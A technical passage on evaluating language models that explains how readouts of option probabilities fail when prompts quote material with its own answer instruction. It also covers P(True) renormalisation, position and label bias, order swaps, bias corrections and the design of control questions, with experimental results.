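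The free replies also distinguished this failure from others with equally low option mass. Falcon-7b-instruct, for example, answered the reading question first on only three prompts, and its main problem was a space missing from its template.

### Deleting the quoted instruction

The replies don't show which part of the prompt caused the models' behavior. The lettered options alone might have led the models to answer with a letter. Guo and colleagues therefore deleted one part of the prompt at a time and left the rest unchanged. The table gives the share of prompts for which the most probable token was an answer letter.

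| Model | Full prompt | Lettered options deleted | Instruction about letters deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 89% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97% | 67% | 0% |
| Phi-3 | 98% | 72% | 50% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 72% | 83% | 2% |

The models usually still produced a letter when the options were removed but the instruction was kept, even though the letters no longer stood for anything. Removing the instruction stopped the letters completely on the Qwen3 models and almost completely on SmolLM2. On Phi-3, the letters disappeared only when both the instruction and the options were removed, so the options also contributed on that model.

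The quoted instruction can have this effect even if it doesn't ask for a letter. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with an instruction to translate the passage into French, six of seven models translated the passage on at least some prompts, and Qwen3-14B did on 31 of 32. A judge model classified these replies. In a check of 100 replies to this and the other versions of the prompt, it agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 99.

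Deletion is a good diagnostic because it tests a cause directly and needs no answer key. But it can remove the symptom without fixing the readout. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the share of letters from 47% to 2%, yet the forecasts still had almost no probability because the template left out the space before them.

### Moving the forecast to the right position

The prefill "Out of 100 such readers, about " starts the reply at the forecast, so the next token is very unlikely to be part of an answer to the reading question. This prefill raised the median option mass above 0.999 on all three Qwen3 models.

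Changes to the prompt were less dependable than the prefill. Guo and colleagues put the reading question between BEGIN and END markers and asked Qwen3-4B not to answer it. The median option mass rose only to 0.004, and 43 of the 64 prompts stayed below 0.5, compared with two after the prefill. They also added the sentence "The question's instruction to answer with a letter is for the readers," which left the median below 0.01 on all three Qwen3 models. Adding a second sentence that restated the forecasting task raised the median to 0.999 or more on the two smaller models but only to 0.002 on Qwen3-14B.

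Rewriting the whole prompt worked much better. GPT-6 Astra, which was not told about the failure, wrote two new versions from a description of the task. Both explained whom the instruction about letters was for and stated which numbers were permitted. On the Qwen3 models, both gave a median above 0.999 without any prefill. If an interface doesn't allow prefilling, a full rewrite is a better first attempt than a warning or a pair of markers. It still needs to be checked on each model, because neither version fixed the problem on Mistral or Falcon, whose templates still lacked the space.

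### Checking the forecasts against the readers' answers

With the prefill, the readout captured the models' forecasts, but those forecasts could still have had no predictive value. Guo and colleagues compared them with the actual results on 240 passages per model. Each model had written its own notes on the passages and answered from them.

They used two measures. The first is the area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers). It is the probability that a randomly chosen passage that the reader got right has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Random forecasts score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Qwen3-4B, for example, answered 160 questions correctly and 80 incorrectly, which gives 12,800 pairs. Its AUC of 0.628 after the prefill means that the forecasts put about 8,040 of those pairs in the right order.

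AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. A model that gives 0.02 to every passage its reader gets right and 0.01 to every other passage has a perfect AUC, although its forecasts are absurd as probabilities. The Brier score does take their size into account. It is the average squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

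$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the reader is right and 0.49 if the reader is wrong. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so anyone can score 0.25 without looking at the passages. Someone who knows that readers succeed at a rate $r$ can do better by forecasting $r$ every time, which scores $r(1-r)$ on average. The last column of the table gives this figure for each model.

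| Model | AUC, no prefill | AUC, prefilled | Brier, no prefill | Brier, prefilled | Brier, always forecasting the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.628 | 0.449 | 0.269 | 0.222 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.486 | 0.644 | 0.535 | 0.246 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.496 | 0.574 | 0.441 | 0.248 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3 average | 0.493 | 0.615 | 0.475 | 0.254 | 0.215 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.523 | 0.604 | 0.264 | 0.252 | 0.243 |

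The prefill raised the average AUC of the Qwen3 models from 0.493, indistinguishable from chance, to 0.615. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.045 to 0.199, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. For Qwen3-14B alone, the interval includes zero.

The Brier score improved by much more, from 0.475 to 0.254, but this is less impressive than it looks. Without the prefill, the option with the highest probability was 10 on 646 of the 720 Qwen3 forecasts, while the readers answered correctly 69% of the time. Replacing all of those forecasts with 0.5 would have brought the score down to 0.25 without any information about the passages. The prefilled forecasts did slightly worse than that on average, and clearly worse than always forecasting the success rate. (A forecaster would not normally know that rate in advance, so the comparison with 0.25 is the fairer one.)

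The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the prefilled forecasts contain some information about which passages the reader will get right. It doesn't show that a forecast of 0.7 means a 70% chance of success. An evaluator could use the forecasts to choose which notes to check first, but would have to recalibrate them on other passages with known outcomes before using them as probabilities.

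Either measure can mislead if reported alone. When Guo and colleagues used the number that each model wrote in its free reply, the Brier score averaged 0.245 across the four models, compared with 0.254 for the prefilled forecasts. The difference could be due to chance, but the written forecasts looked no worse by this measure, even though they ranked the passages less well. Most of them were the same one or two numbers, which happened to be close enough to the success rate to get a good Brier score.

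An evaluator needs to check more than option mass, because two readouts can have nearly the same option mass while one forecasts better. On the three Qwen3 models, deleting the instruction about letters raised the median option mass above 0.9998, about as high as after the prefill. But the average AUC was 0.565 with the deletion and 0.616 with the prefill.

### The same problem in a confidence estimator

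P(True), which asks a model whether its own answer is true, can fail in a similar way. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), mainly for base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found it well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples and less so without them.

The library lm-polygraph applies the method without solved examples. Its prompt, in *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.prompt*, quotes the question and the model's answer, offers "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with "The possible answer is:". The code then reads the probability of the single token "True" without comparing it with that of "False" or checking the labels "(A)" and "(B)".

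Guo and colleagues ran this estimator on 500 questions each from MMLU and TriviaQA, using the same three Qwen3 models with thinking turned off. On TriviaQA, the models understood the task but gave their verdicts as labels, while the readout checked for a different word. For each model, the most probable token was "(A" or "(B" on at least 463 of the 500 questions.

On MMLU, the models mostly answered the quoted question when they should have judged an answer to it. The quoted question includes its own instruction to reply with a letter, and a bare letter from A to D was the most probable token on 387, 496 and 500 questions for the three models in order of size. In many cases it was C or D, which can't be a verdict because the prompt offers only (A) and (B). Guo and colleagues also replaced the model's answer in the prompt with a wrong one. On Qwen3-8B, the most probable token was then always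 a letter. It was the correct answer to the MMLU question 289 times and the wrong answer printed in the prompt only 105 times, so the model was often solving the question again.

They then compared five ways of getting a confidence score for the same answers. The table gives each method's average AUC across the three models. A higher AUC means the score better separates correct answers from wrong ones.

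| Readout | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| "True" alone, as in the library | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" against "False", same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "(A" against "(B", same position | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| "A" against "B" after the prefill "The possible answer is (" | 0.632 | 0.868 |
| "True" alone, quoted instruction deleted | 0.587 | 0.731 |

The library's score was no better than chance on MMLU and slightly worse than chance on TriviaQA. The score in the second row uses the same prompt and position, and differs only in dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". That change alone gave a useful ranking, although the two words together had almost no probability.

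The division helps because the probability of "True" is a product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{True}) = M \times R, \qquad M = P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False}), \qquad R = \frac{P(\text{True})}{M}$$

$M$ is the option mass, and $R$ is the model's preference for "True" over "False". In an invented example, a correct answer has $M = 10^{-12}$ and $R = 0.9$, and a wrong one has $M = 10^{-10}$ and $R = 0.3$. The probability of "True" is $9 \times 10^{-13}$ for the correct answer and $3 \times 10^{-11}$ for the wrong one. The library would therefore assign the wrong answer a confidence score 33 times as high, even though $R$ is higher for the correct answer.

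Something like this happened with Qwen3-4B. On MMLU, $R$ alone had an AUC of 0.674, but correct answers tended to have a smaller $M$, which lowered the AUC of the library's score to 0.423. On TriviaQA, the library's score had an AUC of 0.185, so it was higher for the wrong answer in about four out of five pairs. Renormalising doesn't always help, however. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, correct MMLU answers tended to have a larger $M$, and the library's score had a slightly higher AUC (0.659) than the renormalised one (0.618).

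The choice of readout can change how a method ranks against others. On TriviaQA, the library's default P(True) ranked twelfth among fourteen of the library's estimators that need only one generated answer. The renormalised and prefilled versions of P(True) both beat the best of the fourteen, which had an AUC of 0.815. A researcher who compared only the default estimators would have rejected a method that could have ranked first.

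In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain on different data. They tested 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on true and false statements in eight languages. Dividing P(True) by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised its average AUC from 0.591 to 0.694. The average Brier score improved from 0.379 to 0.269, but this is again worse than answering 0.5 every time.

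Papers that report P(True) don't all compute the same thing. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) compares the highest logit among several spellings of "True" with the highest among the spellings of "False". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) asks for only A or B and doesn't renormalise, because the other tokens had negligible probability. This is reasonable when the chosen label has almost all the probability, since renormalising would then divide by a number close to one and change little. Because the name "P(True)" doesn't specify which tokens were scored or whether their probabilities were renormalised, a paper needs to state both.

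### Why low option mass doesn't settle the matter

Renormalising rescued P(True) but not the forecasts, which stayed at chance until the prefill moved the scored position.

What the model was about to answer may explain the difference between TriviaQA and the forecasting task, but it does not explain the result on MMLU. On TriviaQA, the model was about to give its verdict as a label, so the probabilities of "True" and "False" may have reflected some of that preference. In the forecasting task, it was about to answer a reading question, so there was little reason to expect the ratios between five improbable numbers to track anything. On MMLU, the models were also about to answer the wrong question, but "True" against "False" still had an AUC of 0.660.

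Even two scores from the same position can differ. On MMLU, Qwen3-14B's preference for "True" over "False" had an AUC of 0.715, while its preference for "(A" over "(B" had an AUC of 0.502. The median option mass was about $10^{-10}$ for the words and $2 \times 10^{-12}$ for the labels, so any sensible minimum would have rejected both scores, and only checking them against the answer key showed that the True/False score worked.

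High option mass does not guarantee a valid readout either. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested P(True) on scientific questions by reading the probabilities of the labels (A) and (B), which the prompt asks for. Many models gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, and the scores did not correlate meaningfully with correctness.

Low option mass is a reason to stop and investigate, and the most probable token and the free reply usually show what went wrong. To establish that a score works, an evaluator has to compare it with what it is supposed to measure, such as the readers' actual answers or the correctness of the model's own answers. The comparison should use the exact readout planned for the main run, because changing the position or tokens can change the result.

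### How common the design is

An evaluation design is risky when the prompt quotes material that has its own answer instruction, but the evaluation scores a different set of answers. Guo and colleagues looked for this design in four widely used evaluation packages. Finding it in a package doesn't show that the package's scores are wrong, and the evidence for actual errors varies widely.

The evidence is strongest for lm-polygraph, where the experiments reproduced the library's own scores and showed that these failed to rank correct answers on the Qwen3 models. Most of the library's configurations enable P(True), but the experiments cover only two datasets, so they don't show that all of these configurations are affected equally.

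In OpenCompass, another evaluation package, 27 of 131 configurations with a judge model show the judge a question with lettered options and take the first A or B in its reply as the verdict. A means that the answer under review is correct and B that it is incorrect. If the judge instead repeats the letter of the right option, and that letter is A or B, the software records it as the verdict. Guo and colleagues ran the default MMLU configuration with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge and found 23 wrong verdicts in 1,000. They then reordered the options to test whether the right option's letter was responsible. On 500 pairs of a question and a proposed answer, the judge gave 44 wrong verdicts when that letter matched the wrong verdict and only one when it was C or D. This failure does occur, then, but it affected only about 2% of verdicts in the default order.

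They established only that AlpacaEval has this design. At least 14 of the 805 instructions that it quotes to its judges require a fixed answer format. In the lm-evaluation-harness, none of the 8,412 tasks with a fixed option set quotes a question with its own answer instruction before asking a different one, so ordinary multiple-choice tests are not exposed to this failure. The risk is mainly for judges, self-assessments and forecasts, which have to quote what they assess.

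The forecasting results come from a small range of conditions. The main comparison used seven open models with at most 14 billion parameters, one prompt template, one fixed note and 64 questions per model. Guo and colleagues repeated it with other notes, with questions from a harder test, and with the forecasting instruction in a system message. In each variation, the median option mass stayed below 0.5 for at least six of eight models, but answer letters were the most probable token on most prompts for only three to five of the eight. Low option mass was therefore more common across models than answering the quoted question first.

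Larger models also had this problem. For Qwen3-32B, an answer letter was the most probable token on 35 of the 64 forecasting prompts. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the median combined probability of "True" and "False" was below 0.00001 in the P(True) test. The method needs the probabilities of chosen tokens at a chosen position, so the study does not measure how often commercial models that withhold these probabilities make the same mistake.

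## Control questions and swapped options

Guo and colleagues could test their readouts because they knew which answers were right. A survey of opinions or preferences has no answer key, so the evaluator has to test the readout on control questions. These have the same format as the real items, but the evaluator knows in advance what a working readout should return.

### Five kinds of control

A control should differ from the real items only in its content, with the same system message, option labels, prefill, closing instruction and scoring code. In a test of the reader-forecasting readout, the Qwen3 models would probably have passed a control with the short prompt "Reply with exactly one of: 10, 30, 50, 70, 90. Choose 50." because it leaves out the quoted reading question, which contained the instruction that misled them. They would probably have failed a control that kept the quoted question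 and told them to choose 50 only in the last line, and that failure would have revealed the problem.

The examples in the table are for an evaluation that asks which of two outcomes a model would prefer.

| Control | Example | Working readout | Fault it exposes | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fact | "Which option names the heavier object?" A feather, a car | The car, in both orders | Labels mixed up in the code; a model that is answering something else | A moderate lean towards one label |
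| Plainly better option | Rain falls on Tuesday; a cure for malaria arrives | The cure, in both orders | A model that judges likelihood instead of preference | How the model handles close or contested choices |
| Instructed answer | "For this item, choose B," above two real options | B | Wrong tokens; a prefill that favours one label | A model that ignores the options |
| Identical options | "You receive a pet parrot," twice | 50% each | A lean towards a label or position | A scored position where neither option is live |
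| Question removed | The options of an exam question, alone | Correct no more often than chance | Options that give the answer away | Whether the model relies on them when it has the question |

Control questions about obvious facts, or with one plainly better option, should have the correct answer under each label equally often. If A is correct on every control, a readout that always returns A passes them all. A readout can also pass while looking up the wrong tokens, because a letter with the wrong spacing can still select the right answer. An evaluator should therefore record the total probability on the option tokens for each control, as well as the answer.

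A choice between a cure for malaria and rain is a better control than a choice between gaining and losing money, because the cure is the better outcome but the less likely one. A model that interprets the question as "Which of these will happen?" chooses the rain.

For instructed answers, a useful control is to run the same pair of real options twice, once below the instruction "choose A" and once below "choose B". If the readout returns A both times, either the model can't produce B at that position or the code isn't reading it. The control is meant to test only whether both labels are available, since a model can obey both instructions without reading the outcomes in the options.

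Identical options measure the lean directly, since the content gives no reason to choose either. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested Laya, a small model that scores options directly instead of writing tokens. According to a comment in Laya's code, the raw scores of five identical options spread by 3.59. Before any rescaling, a difference of that size between two options multiplies the odds by 36. A chat model might point out that the options are the same, which lowers the option mass, so an even split means little without knowing the option mass.

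### Position, label and the order swap

A model can favour an option because of its place in the list (position bias) or its letter (label bias). Testing only one ordering cannot distinguish the two. *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering from research literature, gives an example in which accuracy was 84% and had looked unremarkable, but the model chose D on 22 of 50 questions. D was also the last option, so the model might have preferred either the letter or the final place.

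In an order swap, evaluators ask the model about each pair of outcomes twice, first with outcome x as option A, then with outcome y as option A. Mazeika and colleagues used this method in their forced-choice survey of models' preferences. In most of their experiments, they sampled each prompt ten times, then combined the counts from both orders.

The swap changes each outcome's position and label together, so it can cancel position bias and label bias without distinguishing them. To separate them, an evaluator has to change the labels while keeping the order. Researchers disagree about which bias matters more. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier work that found the letters caused more of the bias than the positions did, and another study that found a bias towards A in 43 models even when the options were in random order.

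Two newer tests instead point to position bias. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model picking the best of several pictures chose the first in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% expected by chance, even when meaningless two-character codes replaced A, B, C and D. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), Ovcharov gave models exam options without the question and changed the labels from Latin letters to Cyrillic letters or digits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option about 9% of the time with all three label types, but it chose the last option 41.5% of the time with Latin letters, 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits. One model can evidently have both position and label biases, and evaluators who need to know how much each contributes have to measure them on their own items.

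Swapping the order doesn't help when the options are "Yes" and "No", because each word keeps its meaning wherever it appears. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) replaced the words with X and Y, then averaged the results from two versions, one where X meant yes and one where it meant no. Averaging removes a preference for one of the letters, but not a general tendency to agree. An evaluator can test for that tendency by also asking the opposite question, such as "Is the answer above wrong?"

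### Working out the bias

Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.8 when x is option A, and with probability 0.7 when y is option A. From the first order alone, an evaluator would conclude that the model prefers x, and from the second that it prefers y. To separate the preference from the bias, we can convert the probabilities to log-odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even choice has log-odds of zero. Let $b$ be the bias towards option A, from its position and label combined, and let $d$ be the preference for x over y. If the two simply add, then

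$$b + d = \text{logit}(0.8) = 1.386$$

$$b - d = \text{logit}(0.7) = 0.847$$

Half the sum of the right-hand sides gives $b = 1.12$, and half the difference gives $d = 0.27$. Without the bias, the model would choose x with probability

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.27}} = 0.57$$

The model therefore has a slight preference for x and a much stronger lean towards A.

Averaging the probabilities directly is simpler. The model chose x with probability 0.8 in the first order and 0.3 in the second, so the average is 0.55. The two methods differ more when the bias is strong. If the model chooses A with probabilities 0.99 and 0.97 in the two orders, the direct average is 0.51, while the log-odds method gives 0.64. Both results are valid, but the direct average is the share of replies that would choose x if the order were random, while the log-odds figure estimates the probability that the model would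 choose x with no bias.

The second estimate depends on the additivity assumption, that the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds in both orders, whichever outcome is listed first. Two measurements can't test this, because two unknowns can always fit them exactly. Varying the labels separately gives a test. With position bias $s$ and label bias $l$, the log-odds of choosing x are

$$\text{logit}\,P(x) = d \pm s \pm l$$

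where $s$ is positive when x comes first and $l$ is positive when x has the label A. The four combinations of order and label give four measurements for three unknowns. If additivity holds, the two combinations in which x has opposite signs for $s$ and $l$ have the same sum as the other two, since both sums equal $2d$. A large gap between the sums means that the assumption fails for that item.

With more than two options, the evaluator can rotate the list so that each option appears once in every position. The evaluator then averages each option's log-probability over the rotations and renormalises to get the corrected distribution. For two options, this is the same as the calculation above. Khan and L used every rotation for questions with up to five options, and six random orders for questions with twelve.

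### Does a flip mean indifference?

When a model chooses A in both orders, it chooses a different outcome each time. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. GPT-4o chose A in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B in both orders when its preference was weak.

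They also found that combining both orders gave utilities that predicted held-out choices better. They take this as strong evidence that models have learned to choose A to express indifference. A fixed bias towards A is a simpler explanation. In the additive model, A wins in both orders whenever $d$ is between $-b$ and $b$, so the bias would decide the choices on which the model has little preference and leave the others unchanged. Combining both orders would cancel this bias, which should also improve the predictions. The results therefore support treating a flip as a weak preference, but they don't show that the model uses A to express indifference.

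Counting replies can also hide a preference that the probabilities would show. With $b = 5$ and $d = 0.5$, the corrected probability of x is 0.62, but the model chooses A 99.6% of the time in one order and 98.9% in the other. If the evaluator samples ten replies in each order, all twenty will be A about 86% of the time, and the evaluator will then record an even split between the two options.

Position bias can distort comparisons between models. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four models which of two attributes an update should improve, then swapped the order of the options. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B rarely changed their choice after the swap, while Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed theirs on nearly half of the decisive pairs. The study counts a disagreement between orders as a tie, which pulls the score towards 50%. Two models with identical preferences could therefore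 get different scores if one has a stronger position bias.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried other labels, such as Red and Blue or Alpha and Beta, and the utilities correlated strongly across labels on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But these utilities average over both option orders, so the correlations don't show that the individual choices were free of label bias.

### The bias changes with the items

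It would be convenient to measure a model's bias once and subtract it everywhere. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, provide good evidence against doing so. They had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, or which of two professional tasks to do, and then start on the one they chose. They randomised the order and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a score $\beta$ and the first position has a constant advantage $\alpha$:

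$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{first}) = \beta_{\text{first}} - \beta_{\text{second}} + \alpha$$

The table gives $\alpha$ for seven of the models on the Elo scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A positive value means the model favours the first option. The bias of 1.12 in the worked example would be about 194 points.

| Model | Bias on questions | Bias on professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
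| Llama 3.3 70B | 483 | 964 |
| Mistral Large | −244 | 716 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −374 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −284 | 196 |
| Opus 4.6 | −162 | 34 |
| GPT 5.4 | −62 | −78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −64 | 16 |

Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second question by about 5 to 1 but the first task by about 3 to 1. Subtracting its bias on questions from its choices between tasks would leave a bias of 480 points, more than twice the original task bias. Models that reasoned before answering had smaller biases on average, 94 points on questions compared with 230 for the others.

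Even within one set of items, option order can change individual answers while the average bias stays near zero. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats political science studies with a model, sent each of 493 requests twice and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the options changed the winner much more often, on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. In the second study, the average bias was only 0.003 on the probability scale because the flips in the two directions nearly cancelled.

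A similar cancellation appears in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), which used a Korean test of social bias. Option position alone made 7.8% of items switch between abstaining and answering, but using a single order changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points. One order may be enough for an overall percentage if a check shows that the flips cancel, but claims about individual items require testing every item in both orders.

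### Corrections that skip the second order

Asking every question in every order multiplies the cost, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the bias from fewer passes. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed calibrating the readout with a content-free input. The evaluator replaces the content of the item with something like "N/A" and reads the probabilities of the options. Any preference in that result must come from the format. The correction divides each option's probability on the real item by its probability on the content-free one and renormalises:

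$$q_i = \frac{p_i / p_i^{\text{cf}}}{\sum_j p_j / p_j^{\text{cf}}}$$

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.75 for "N/A" and 0.80 for a real item. Dividing each option's probability for the real item by its probability for "N/A" gives 1.07 for A and 0.80 for B. Rescaling these ratios to sum to 1 gives A a corrected probability of 0.57. This is equivalent to subtracting the bias measured on "N/A", in log-odds, from the real item's log-odds.

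PriDe, a method Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, estimates the bias from real items instead. The evaluator rotates the options on a small sample of items, estimates how much probability each label attracts regardless of content, and divides the label probabilities on the remaining items by that estimate. The remaining items then need only one option order. For two options, this is roughly the same as averaging $b$ over the sample and subtracting that average from the results for the other items.

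Both methods were useful for models that needed them, but both estimate a bias on one set of inputs and correct for it on another. The reversals in *AI Revealed Preferences* show how badly this can fail when the inputs differ. PriDe carries less of this risk if its sample comes from the same items, but it still misses differences between items. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reports that in tests from 2024, written answers were more robust to reordered options and reworded questions than first-token probabilities, even corrected ones.

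Guo and colleagues point out that these corrections work within the option set and assume that the scored position is right. They adjust how probability is divided among the options, whether the options' total probability is 0.99 or $10^{-12}$. The order swap has the same basic limitation. In the reader-forecasting test without a prefill, the Qwen3 models' forecasts nearly all favoured 10. Correcting for that bias would have spread the forecasts out and made them look more sensible, even though the models were still answering the reading question. The evaluator should therefore check the option mass before correcting the bias.

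### Answers that come from the options alone

A model may choose the right answer without needing the question. Controls that remove the question and keep the options can detect this. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three tests of science and general knowledge. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on school science questions.

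Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measured how much the options contribute when the question is present. They took the two highest-scoring options, compared their scores with and without the question, and split the gap between them into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{choice}} = S_0(x_1) - S_0(x_2)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{question}} = \big[S(x_1) - S(x_2)\big] - \Delta_{\text{choice}}$$

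Here $S$ is the log-probability of an option with the question and $S_0$ is its log-probability without it. They call a decision choice-sensitive if the first part is larger than the second. For example, if the winner leads by 1.0 with the question and by 0.7 without it, the options account for 0.7 of the lead and the question for 0.3.

A decision is choice-sensitive if the options themselves favour the winning answer over the runner-up and contribute more than half of its lead. The answer can still be correct, and the model may still have understood the question. In tests of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, 20% to 40% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt listed the options, compared with 50% to 60% when the model scored each answer as a continuation of the question. With listed options, larger models were not reliably less sensitive and were sometimes more so. Newer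 models may differ.

Position bias can look like knowledge in this test. Ovcharov used a Ukrainian examination for judges with four options per question. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, above the 25% expected by chance. But it chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct on 29% of those items, so this bias explains the score.

Ovcharov separated the two by moving the correct option into each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the correct answer in position $j$ equals the rate $q_j$ at which it chooses that position anyway. These rates add up to one, so

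$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answer in position } j) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j = 0.25$$

Position bias alone gives an average of 25%, however strong it is, so anything above that must come from the content. Sonnet 4.6 had a strong position bias, scoring 12.2% with the correct answer first and 65.0% with it last, but its average was 36%. GPT-5.6 had little position bias and averaged 50%. Swapping the options therefore removes position bias from the score but not the effect of clues in the content. Ovcharov found no such clues in a different law exam, whose options were references such as "i and iii" that meant nothing without the question.

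How serious this is depends on how the model found the answer. Balepur and colleagues read 180 written explanations from models that had seen only the options. Some used shallow cues, such as which number looked messiest. Others recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. On the school science test, when models guessed the question, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they then chose correctly, compared with 9% if they chose wrongly. A test that rewards this reasoning still measures some knowledge, though perhaps not the knowledge it was meant to measure.

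The test doesn't carry over well to preferences, because the options contain nearly everything the model is supposed to judge. Reversing the question to ask which outcome the model would less like to see is more informative. If the model chooses the same outcome for both questions, in both option orders, it is probably responding to something other than the question, such as how striking an outcome is.

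### How many controls to run

Thirty passes out of 30 are less reassuring than they look. If a readout fails on a share $f$ of such items, it passes $n$ independent controls with probability $(1-f)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

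| Controls | Highest failure rate after no failures | Highest failure rate after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A broken readout can also pass by luck. If it returns A or B at random on some items, it will be right on half of them, so a failure rate of 9.5% could mean that the readout is broken on 19% of items. Requiring each control to pass in both orders helps, because a random readout then passes only a quarter of the time, and one that always returns A never passes. After 30 controls pass in both orders, the readout could still be broken on about 13% of items, and after 100, on about 4%.

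These figures assume that the controls are independent and resemble the items they stand for. Asking "Which is heavier, a feather or a car?" 100 times tests only one question, and asking 100 versions with different objects is not much better. The two orders of one pair also count as one control. Each model, prefill and template needs its own controls. The evaluator shouldn't pool different types of control, since 100 correct responses to "choose B" don't make up for six failures on obvious facts.

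For most studies, 100 varied controls of each pass-or-fail type would be sensible. They take little compute compared with the main run, and checking the first 10 or 20 is usually enough to reveal a completely broken readout.

Questions with identical options need a different standard because they measure the size of a bias rather than give a pass or fail. If the readout includes probabilities, it gives the bias on each pair directly, so 30 different pairs show both the average bias and how much it varies. If the interface returns only text, 100 replies to one pair are enough to distinguish an even split from a 65/35 split, but not from a 55/45 split.

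### Controls for contested items

A readout can pass all 100 obvious facts in both orders and still have the bias of 1.12 from the worked example. If the preference for the correct answer is 6 in log-odds, the model chooses it with probability 0.999 when it is option A and 0.992 when it is option B, so these questions don't reveal the bias. On a contested pair with a preference of 0.27, the same bias reverses the answer when the preferred option is B.

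The published results fit this pattern, although they come from different models and prompts. Khan and L divided Laya's answers into three equal groups by confidence. Reordering the options changed 54% of the least confident answers and 8% of the most confident. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options on a law-school admission test, where one answer is clearly right, changed frontier models' answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of items. On the attributes in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, two models changed nearly half of their answers when the order changed.

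Models may also respond to contested items with replies that the option set doesn't include. A model that readily picks the heavier object in a control question may answer a question about abortion by describing both sides or declining to choose, which lowers the probability of A and B. In that case, the controls test the readout under conditions that the real items don't meet.

Better controls keep as much of the contested item as possible. Suppose the real item asks which statement the model agrees with more:

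> A. The government should raise the tax on petrol.
> B. The government should lower the tax on petrol.

One control keeps both statements but changes the question to which one supports a higher tax. It matches the real item in topic, length and tone, and has a known answer. Another control puts "For this item, choose B" above the statements to test whether the model will write a bare letter next to that content. A third keeps the topic but makes one option plainly better, for example by pairing a government that publishes accurate figures on the petrol tax with one that publishes false figures. This control is the closest to the real item because it is the only one that requires the model to judge which option is better.

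Controls need to match the test items in length, because longer options may increase position bias. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, position biases tended to be larger on the professional tasks, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues suggest the tasks' longer descriptions may be why. Controls also need to match in tone. The same models strongly avoided obscene questions, by a pooled 463 Elo points, and questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, by 310. Results from polite controls are therefore weak evidence about hostile or distressing items.

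The evaluator can check whether the controls match the real items by comparing option mass on the two sets. If the median is 0.99 on the controls and 0.30 on the real items, the controls are too easy, even if all of them pass. Similar medians make a match more plausible, but the two sets could still produce different errors.

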